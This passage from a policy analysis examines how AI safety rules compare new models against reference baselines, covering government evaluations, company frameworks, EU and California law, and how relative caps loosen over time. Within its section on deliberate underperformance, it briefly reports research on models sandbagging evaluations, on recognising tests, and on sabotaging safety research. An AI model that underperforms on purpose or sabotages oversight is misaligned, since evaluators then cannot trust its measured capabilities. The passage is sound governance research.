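Wallace and colleagues emphasized the comparison with already released models more than OpenAI had before, because a developer can do little once the weights are public. They also warn that developers must consider absolute risk, since a series of small advances can add up to a dangerous one. OpenAI asked whether the advance would be significant but set no limit in points, so an outsider can't check its answer.

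### Government evaluations of open-weight models

Governments now make similar comparisons. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. CAISI rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind closed models on short cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

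To compare models across many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the results, assuming that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise a success rate of 1% to about 9% and a rate of 50% to about 91%. A cap stated in these points would limit a model to roughly a fixed multiple of the reference model's success rate when success is rare, and would still set a limit when success is common. However, a single ability number can hide the fact that a model is unusually good at one dangerous task and ordinary at the rest.

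*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much the choice of reference model matters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks. GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model, scored 24%. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading US models step 28.5. If a cap let a new model score at most 5 points above the reference on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 would fail against GLM-5.2 but pass easily against the leading US models.

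The evaluators had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The public cannot do that, so a cap that used these scores would compare Kimi K3 with versions of those models that attackers do not have. The version of o3 without refusals raises the same problem. Wallace and colleagues defend it as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from a hosted model by evading its safeguards.

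### The developer's previous model as the reference

When UK AISI tests a closed model before release, it often compares it with the developer's previous model. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published by US AISI and UK AISI in November 2024, compared the upgrade with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models. The upgrade solved 36% of UK AISI's tasks for people with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, while the best reference model solved 29%. On US AISI's 40 public challenges, the upgrade solved 32.5% and the best reference model solved 35%. A month later, the reference models in the evaluation of o1 included o1-preview.

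UK AISI has used the same design to study behaviour as well as skill. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, along with Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, to see whether they would sabotage safety research.

The two institutes presented the comparisons in 2024 as an aid to interpreting the results and set no cap on the difference between models. In their report on o1, they explain that models the public has used for several months help in judging what a new model's scores might mean in practice.

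### When nobody knows the right answer

These tests need an answer key or a way to check success, which may not exist for a long plan that nobody has carried out. MARIA, the framework that Chen and colleagues designed for organisations replacing an existing process with AI, offers three kinds of comparison for such cases:

- Predictability is how consistently each system responds when evaluators repeat or reword a question.
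- Capability covers benchmark scores and practical measures such as agreement with human reviewers.
- Interaction dominance is how the systems fare against each other in automatically scored games, for example trying to change the other's stated beliefs.

One system ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every chosen dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise the evaluators declare the two incomparable.

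Chen and colleagues tested part of the framework at an organisation where two people score each application and a third steps in if their scores differ too much. An AI system replaced one reviewer. Both the AI and the humans scored consistently, but the AI agreed with a human less often than two humans agreed with each other. Without correct scores to compare against, nobody can tell whether the AI or the humans were wrong.

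For dangerous knowledge, the predictability measure can be misleading, because a model that gives the same working recipe every time is both more predictable and more dangerous. The framework also assumes that the existing system's risk is acceptable, which a safety regulator may doubt. Finally, agreement between the two systems is weak evidence if one learned from the other's outputs.

The framework's advice to save scarce expert checks for critical cases is more useful here. In a paired comparison, questions on which both models give equivalent answers add nothing to the difference in their scores, whether the answers are right or wrong. If two models agree on 900 of 1,000 questions, experts need to grade only the other 100 to measure the gap, though they would still not know how dangerous either model is.

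### Unequal elicitation

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting it to show its full ability. In the invented figures below, the rule again allows a gap of 5 points.

| Elicitation | New model | Reference | Measured gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full for both | 60% | 50% | 10 points | Fails |
| Weak for the new model | 53% | 50% | 3 points | Passes |
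| Weak for the reference | 60% | 40% | 20 points | Fails |
| Same small budget for both | 48% | 45% | 3 points | Passes |

A developer that wants its model to pass therefore has a reason to test the new model carelessly and the reference thoroughly. Errors also happen without that motive. The version of o1 that the two institutes tested had trouble using software tools, and they warned that a better-adjusted version might have scored higher. When CAISI ran mathematics tests without a prompt recommended by GLM-5.2's developer, scores were 5% to 10% lower, which is as large as many plausible tolerances.

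The failure in the last row of the table is the least obvious, because the testers treated both models alike. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more than older ones from a larger budget of tokens per task. For one recent model, the estimated length of cyber task it could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take, rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

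An equal but small budget can therefore hide most of the new model's advantage. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI recommends reporting how scores change with the budget instead of a single score. An auditor could then see whether the new model was still improving when the test ended.

### Deliberate underperformance and saturated tests

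A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If the new model does this, the measured gap shrinks. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *New Frontier AI Trends Report released*, UK AISI found that some models can underperform strategically when told to, but it had not yet seen evidence of models attempting this spontaneously.

A model has to recognise tests to underperform only in them. In the 2026 case study, four models did little better than chance at telling UK AISI's simulated coding sessions from real ones. This is reassuring for tests built with that much care, but a list of exam questions about pathogens is probably much easier to recognise as a test.

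A test can also be too easy to show differences between models. On three sets of advanced school mathematics problems, CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and four other leading models all fell between 95% and 100%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. An auditor who used only the mathematics tests would have found almost no difference between these two models.

A test that is too hard has the same effect. In the gpt-oss study, without hints, every model failed every simulated network attack, so the measured difference was zero. An auditor should therefore choose tests on which the reference scores well away from both 0% and 100%, and replace them as models improve.

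### Keeping the reference available

New tests are useful only if they can also be run on the reference model. This is straightforward with an open-weight reference, because an auditor can store the weights and run the model again years later. UK AISI notes that a provider cannot change or retire an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It first reproduced some of the developer's published results to check that the set-up worked.

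A model's score depends on how it is run as well as on its weights. CAISI had to choose between two versions of GLM-5.2 with different numerical precision, and picked the one the developer appears to offer users. CAISI's report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the later joint assessment gives it 24%, perhaps because the set-up changed. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is nearly 11 points by the first figure and 8 by the second. A rule that names an archived reference model should therefore also specify the prompts, tools and token budget, and require the auditor to run both models again instead of reusing an old score.

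A competitor's hosted model is a less dependable reference. The provider can alter it, add filters or withdraw it, and an auditor who wants the version without safeguards needs the provider's help. Recording the exact version, as the institutes did for o1's references, does not keep it available. Saved results help only with tests already run on the model. UK AISI limited its comparison of open and closed models to 70 of its 96 short cyber tasks to include historical results.

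A regulator might approve an open-weight model because it is no more dangerous than a competitor's hosted model. Nobody can recall the open-weight model, so its risk remains even if the competitor later shuts down the hosted model or strengthens its safeguards.

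## The baselines that company policies and laws name

The government institutes compared models without setting a limit on the difference, but company safety policies and some laws attach consequences to a comparison, such as stronger safeguards, outside testing or an export licence. Their effect depends on which baseline they use, whether it changes over time, and who judges the result.

Most company policies set capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company must add safeguards or stop development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are similar, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their own frameworks in February 2025.

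Three government texts also name baselines. One is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Another is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The third is a US export rule on AI model weights from January 2025, which the Commerce Department withdrew that May.

| Text | Baseline | Fixed or moving | Who judges |
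|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, AI research | Its researchers' 2024 baseline | Fixed | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, biology | Tools of 2023 | Fixed | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Historical rate of AI progress | Fixed, if the period is stated | Google DeepMind |
| Meta (2025) | What is possible without the model | Moving | Meta |
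| Microsoft (2025) | Current tools, including open-weight models | Moving | Microsoft |
| Amazon (2025) | Public research and tools such as internet search | Moving | Amazon |
| EU Code | A "safe reference model" | Chosen for each new model | The developer, then the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Public information from sources other than AI models | Moving | The developer, then the state attorney general and courts |
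| US export rule (withdrawn) | The most powerful open-weight model | Moving | The exporter, then the Commerce Department |

### Dated baselines

OpenAI's first biological threshold, called High, covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the tools of 2021 are in effect a pre-AI baseline.

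A model's rating against a fixed baseline doesn't change as competing models improve. OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High in biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the same decision for both versions of GPT-6.2 and notes that scores on the High-level biological tests had fallen slightly. GPT-6.2 would have shown no added danger on those tests if compared with the previous model, but it still needs its safeguards when compared with the tools of 2021.

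Once all the leading models have passed this threshold, it no longer distinguishes between them. For further warning, OpenAI relies on a second threshold, Critical, which is an absolute cap that makes no reference to 2021. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

Recreating the tools of 2021 is also hard. A trial held today can block chatbots and AI search answers, but the control group will still find papers, videos and forum posts published since then. These make the control group more successful than it would have been in 2021, so the trial will probably understate the uplift that OpenAI's threshold describes. Anthropic's baseline date is 2023, and GPT-4 came out in March of that year, so anyone who uses this baseline has to say whether the tools of 2023 include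 AI.

Setting a date for the baseline does not specify how large the tolerance is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among 100,000 people with the required background, that range runs from 10 people to all 100,000. The commentary still calls the new framework clearly better than the one it replaced.

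A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI research if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. OpenAI's staff already had chatbots in 2024, so this is a post-AI baseline fixed at that year. No version of GPT-5.6 reached the threshold, but GPT-6.2 Astra did. OpenAI described it as the first model at this level that it had released outside the company.

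Outsiders can hardly check that comparison, because only OpenAI has records of how its researchers worked in 2024. Many of its current researchers may have joined later, so they have no 2024 baseline of their own. Asking the others how much faster they are now would not be conclusive, since the developers in METR's trial misjudged how much their own speed had changed.

The Critical threshold for AI research is easier to check because one of its two alternative conditions includes a number. A model meets that condition if it brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Applying the condition still requires someone to decide what counts as a generational improvement.

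For the same danger, Anthropic has used a threshold of two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, compressed into one. That is twice the 2018–2024 average, while OpenAI's threshold is five times the 2024 pace. If progress in 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as the 2018–2024 average, OpenAI's threshold is 7.5 times that average. Google DeepMind also compares AI progress with historical rates. A past rate is a natural reference because the danger is acceleration, which can only be measured against an earlier speed.

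### Which versions apply

OpenAI was still using its April 2025 thresholds in late 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had called for a broader approach than the existing framework and promised a revision. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the framework to a new model, called it the company's first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 announcement. The GPT-6.2 assessments in November used the same levels.

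OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. The company described its older framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new document repeats the 2021 baseline word for word but omits the 2024 baseline for AI research. Its tiers for loss of control instead compare models with expert humans.

Anthropic's wording has changed more. Its first policy, in September 2023, covered models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a non-AI baseline, such as search engines or textbooks. The October 2024 version instead described an ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic then used the comparison with 2023 tools mainly to measure "significantly".

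Google DeepMind's September 2025 version describes a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Additional" implies a baseline, but the word alone doesn't show whether that baseline is a world without AI or one with the models already on sale.

### Moving baselines

Amazon's 2025 framework counts material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". This is easy to test, because researchers can give a control group whatever is available on the day of the test. But a free chatbot is a publicly available tool, and internet search, the comparison Amazon had in mind, includes AI answers. The same words can describe a pre-AI baseline or a post-AI one, and the pre-AI baseline is much stricter.

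Microsoft removed that ambiguity by counting currently available open-weight models as part of the baseline. An auditor can check this comparison more easily than most, because the reference models stay available. Under this baseline, a new model that is only as capable as the best open-weight model provides no uplift, even if both are dangerous.

Meta's 2025 framework placed a model in its most serious level if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If Meta could not reduce the risk, it had to stop development. A model that gave significant uplift without enabling a whole scenario belonged to a lower level, where Meta would withhold release but could continue development.

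Uniqueness, read literally, is a demanding condition. Suppose one novice in 1,000 can already carry out an attack with existing tools, and a new model raises that to one in two. The model enables 500 times as many novices to carry out the attack, but it is not the only way to do so. Similarly, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would be unique.

OpenAI's rule for choosing which dangers to track handles this better, though OpenAI credits Meta with influencing its criteria. A danger must be "net new", meaning that nobody could currently achieve the outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI. The outcome includes its scale, its cost and the kind of actor who achieves it, so an attack that becomes 500 times as common is new in scale even if a few people could always manage it. OpenAI again gives 2021 as an example of the relevant date.

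Some policies rely on baselines that change over time without calling them baselines. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks covers a model that removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Once attackers have other automated tools, a bottleneck may no longer exist for a new model to remove. As defenders improve, reasonably well-defended targets become harder to attack, so a model of fixed ability could fall back below the threshold.

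A document can also combine two baselines that conflict. The *Frontier Governance Framework* puts a model in the lowest biological tier if it offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, with no date given. A model belongs in the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. In the worked example, 2% of novices succeeded using search without AI and 5% using search with AI answers. A model that raised the success rate to 6% would improve on modern search by one percentage point but triple the rate with older tools, so it could fit both tiers. Only the second tier's baseline stays fixed over time, because it is tied to a year.

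A company that prefers a moving baseline could avoid most of these problems by publishing a dated list of the permitted tools with each test. The result would apply only to that date, but another team could repeat the test.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

The EU Code, published in July 2025, has the most detailed relative test of these texts. It lets a developer do less work on a new model that is no riskier than a model already judged safe. The developer applies the test separately to each systemic risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control, so a model can pass for one and fail for another.

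The developer first has to find a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions.

1. The reference was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, must have received a report on it.
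2. The developer has enough information about the reference's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for others when the developer has all the necessary information, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference's risks are unacceptable.

The second condition usually rules out a competitor's closed model but can allow an open-weight one. Under the first, a model released before July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the Code's assessment, so only the third condition prevents a developer from using a dangerous old model as its reference.

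The developer then compares the two models, again under three conditions.

1. It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
3. It knows of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk, and has no other reason to believe the risk has increased.

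In the general form of a relative cap, the benchmark condition has a factor of 1 and a margin of almost zero. This is stricter than a tolerance of 5 points, and random error makes it stricter still. If two models are equally capable, the new one will score higher on about half of the benchmarks by chance. With five benchmarks whose errors are independent, the probability that it scores no higher on any of them is about 1 in 32.

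The outcome therefore depends on what counts as a negligible margin. In the earlier 400-question example, the difference between two models was uncertain by about 2.6 points in either direction, even after pairing. A margin that wide would let most equally capable models pass, but it would also often pass a model that was truly 2 points better on every benchmark. The Code requires developers to allow for uncertainty with a safety margin, which should count against the new model.

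GPT-6.2 Astra shows how the conditions work together. If OpenAI wanted to show that this model was similarly safe or safer than GPT-6 Astra on biological risk, the slight fall in its scores on the High-level biological tests would help. But Mowshowitz also reports small net progress on the Critical-level tests, and the Code requires that no relevant score be higher. The model had also become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around its safeguards), and OpenAI adjusted its refusals in response. Unless that fully restored the earlier protection, the model would also fail the third condition. Neither problem would have shown up in a comparison of average biology scores.

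If a model passes, its developer no longer has to arrange independent external evaluation of that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the model passes for every systemic risk identified, the developer can also skip the updates to its risk report that the Code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes this last exemption.

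The exemption from external evaluation is hard to justify when the comparison is doubtful, because an outside evaluator is the most likely to notice the problem. The developer chooses the reference, runs the benchmarks and decides whether it knows of any relevant difference. The AI Office can question the result, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but it sees the comparison only after the developer has made it.

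If a reference model later loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another suitable one or carry out the assessments it had skipped. The new model may stay on the market in the meantime. This rule is one of the few in these texts that cover a reference model that turns out to be dangerous.

### Information that is already public

SB 53 handles public knowledge differently. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving one of several listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

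The definition excludes risk from information that a model outputs if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model. The baseline therefore grows as people publish new material, but it does not include chatbots already on the market.

The last few words of SB 53's exclusion address a gap in an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 had a similar exclusion for information that an ordinary person could find in sources other than a "covered model", a term that applied only to the largest models. A smaller open-weight model could therefore have counted as a public source, and its answers could have excused the same answers from a larger one. SB 53 does not close this gap completely, because a developer could still argue that a website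 is the source if somebody has posted a chatbot's answer there.

The exclusion is easy to apply when a model repeats a page from a textbook, because the developer can produce the textbook. It is much harder to apply to the kind of help that the uplift trials measured. A model might gather 40 facts from 40 papers, put them in order, explain them to a novice and then work out why an experiment failed. Each fact is public, but there may be no public source that contains the combination or the advice. The exclusion covers this help only if "substantially similar form" is read broadly, and a reading that broad would cover much of what makes a model dangerous.

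OpenAI's description of its second biological tier supports the narrow reading. The tier includes information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet, as well as successful troubleshooting. A developer that says its model has reached this tier can't easily argue that the model only repeats public information.

To use the exclusion, a developer needs to find only one public source, while a regulator who wants to defeat it has to prove that no sufficiently similar source exists anywhere. The regulator's task would be easier if the law required developers to identify the source in advance.

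New York's RAISE Act had no exclusion for public information when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It covered harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's conduct had to have been a substantial factor. The availability of the same information elsewhere could have been relevant to that test but would not have automatically settled it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments modelled on California's law, whose definition of catastrophic risk contains an exclusion for public information.

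### The best open-weight model as a benchmark

The US export rule would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. It set an absolute limit, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But it exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one.

This reasoning is stronger than most marginal-risk arguments because the rule was about possession of the weights, and a foreign buyer who can download a better model gains little from a licence to import a worse one.

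The exemption would have shortened the controls considerably. By CAISI's overall measure, the open-weight GLM-5.2 roughly matched a closed model released six months earlier. If the rule had still been in force and officials had used that measure, closed models would have started to become exempt from the rule about six months after release. If officials had used training compute instead, the controls might have lasted longer, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

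Either measure reduces a model to one number, so the exemption would also cover a closed model that was weaker overall but better at finding software flaws. Comparing each dangerous ability separately, as the EU test does, would prevent this but require more testing.

The EU Code similarly exempts developers from its security rules for any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. These rules mainly protect against theft, so the comparison again concerns what a thief would gain. The same argument doesn't hold for safeguards on a hosted chatbot, because many people who would misuse a chatbot can't run a large model themselves.

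### Who can enforce the comparison

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders advises on whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes judging whether a model has reached a threshold as a holistic judgement of all the evidence, and lets the company choose whether to consult outside experts.

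OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so protections could change even if the baseline stays the same.

SB 53 gives some of these voluntary baselines legal force. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under this law, so the 2021 biological baseline is now part of a document that California can enforce. The 2024 baseline for AI research appears only in the older framework.

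A developer may still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A dated baseline has an advantage here, because anyone who compared the two versions would see that "2021" had become "2025". A baseline of "publicly available tools" shifts as new products appear, without an edit that a regulator could notice.

Enforcing the result of a comparison is harder than enforcing its wording. To show that OpenAI had wrongly placed a model below the biological threshold, the attorney general would have to establish what novices could do with the tools of 2021, what they can do with the model, and how large a difference counts as "meaningful". The first two questions are empirical, and a large enough study might answer them approximately. OpenAI has not given a number for the third, so a court would have to supply one or defer to the company's judgement.

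## How relative caps loosen over time

Even with an agreed tolerance, a relative cap can loosen because its reference changes. Suppose a rule lets each new model raise novices' success rate at a harmful task by up to 5 percentage points over the previous model. Without AI, 2% of novices succeed, and each release adds 2 points.

| Release | Success rate | Increase over previous release | Increase over no AI |
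|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 6% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 8% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 22% | 2 points | 20 points |

Every release passes when it is compared with the previous one. If the reference stays at the original 2%, the ceiling is 7% and the third release fails. With a tolerance of m points, a moving reference allows a success rate of up to 2% + n × m after n releases. Ten releases that each used the full 5 points would raise the rate to 52%, even if nobody cheated and every measurement was accurate.

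Tolerances expressed as factors compound. If each model must stay within 1 bit of its predecessor, it can at most double the probability of any output. After ten generations, that probability can be up to 2^10, or 1,024, times the original, so an answer that the first reference gave once in a million attempts may appear about once in a thousand.

Developers also control the number of steps. A model that would add 10 points fails the 5-point rule, but its developer could reach the same level by releasing five versions that add 2 points each. The drift is faster if companies may measure against the riskiest model on the market, whoever made it. Ten companies that each release two models a year would then add 40 points a year if each model is 2 points above the last.

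### Warnings about post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* and found that companies don't consistently specify whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline. They worry about a shift towards post-AI baselines, because each model can then look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues share this concern and add that developers use several other references, including human performance and their own previous models. "No significant increase" can therefore mean different things in two companies' reports.

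Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last is the hardest to follow, because aggregate risk includes the risk from other companies' models, and nobody can recall the open-weight ones.

Two earlier papers identified parts of the problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports measuring the increase in risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but says the increase should be stated in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. It also warns that if companies' thresholds take account of the risk they expect from competitors, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations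 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with available ones can be informative, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. A cap set at a fixed multiple of the reference model produces this pattern, while one set a fixed number of points above it produces steady growth. The paper objects most strongly to approving a company's open-weight release by comparing it with the company's previous one, a practice it calls "a slippery slope".

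### Clauses about competitors

A company's requirements can also loosen when another company has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research nonprofit, counted 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasons in any detail.

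Anthropic said in its May 2025 policy that it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic promised that if it did this, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act. The first version of the policy, in 2023, allowed such loosening only in an "extreme emergency" and required consultation with governments.

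According to OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a competitor's unprotected model could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that this has happened and judges that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and provide evidence that they are.

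The requirement to remain more protective is weak on its own. If OpenAI's filters stop 99% of harmful requests and a competitor's stop 50%, OpenAI could lower its own to 51% and still be more protective, though it would let through 49 times as many harmful requests. How far OpenAI can loosen its filters therefore depends mostly on the word "meaningfully", and OpenAI gives no number for it.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September but kept a narrower provision for adjusting security levels if a model isn't meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

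### The current versions

OpenAI's clause is still in place, but the company is rewriting the framework that contains it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic replaced its clause with a different structure. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in December. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this included a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the industry, and it does not unconditionally promise to follow those recommendations.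 The company describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Competitors now appear in three commitments. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

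| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
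| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The list omits the case the old clause addressed, in which a competitor has an equally capable model and poor safeguards. Anthropic makes no commitment to delay in that case, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the list does not cover. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarises the change as the end of the commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if somebody else has released one first.

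The new policy does make this reasoning easier to see. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If the company judges the industry-wide risk high and proceeds partly because its own model would add little, it has to publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, a decision normally left to the chief executive and one other officer. These procedures would document a gradual rise in risk, but they set no upper limit on it.

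A company can also loosen a cap by redefining the reference. Anthropic's threshold for AI research was once double the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. If the fastest such period was 1.5 times as fast as the old average, the threshold has risen from 2 to at least 3 times that average. The July revision also clarifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors hold the overall pace steady. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not show. The change may well be justified, but it permits more AI-driven acceleration before the recommended safeguards apply.

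### What a company would have to verify

Williams and colleagues break the decision to lower safeguards into three judgements, and doubt that a company could make any of them reliably.

First, the company must establish that the competitor's model has passed the relevant capability threshold. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a company may have only press releases and test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. If the company overestimates the competitor's model as a result, it has a reason to lower its own safeguards.

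The company must then show that the competitor lacks equivalent safeguards. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and others, such as measures taken during training, may not show in a model's behaviour. Two companies can also achieve the same protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to have no rigorous way of measuring how well their own safeguards work, which makes comparing them with a competitor's even less reliable. Commercial pressure could bias both judgements in the same direction.

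Finally, the company must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say that even if the two models were equally capable, would-be attackers would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can help an attacker more together than either can alone.

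The first two conditions matter a great deal in the opening example, where the true reference falls from 10% to 6% if half of the would-be attackers do not use the existing model. If 1,000 people attempt the task and a second, equally capable model loses its safeguards, successes rise from about 60 to about 100, although the argument from competition implies no increase.

The argument fits other kinds of harm even less well. Bad medical advice or encouragement of suicide harms the people who use a model, so the harm grows with the number of users exposed to weak safeguards, whatever competitors do. For loss of control, if two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make one another more dangerous.

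### How standards erode

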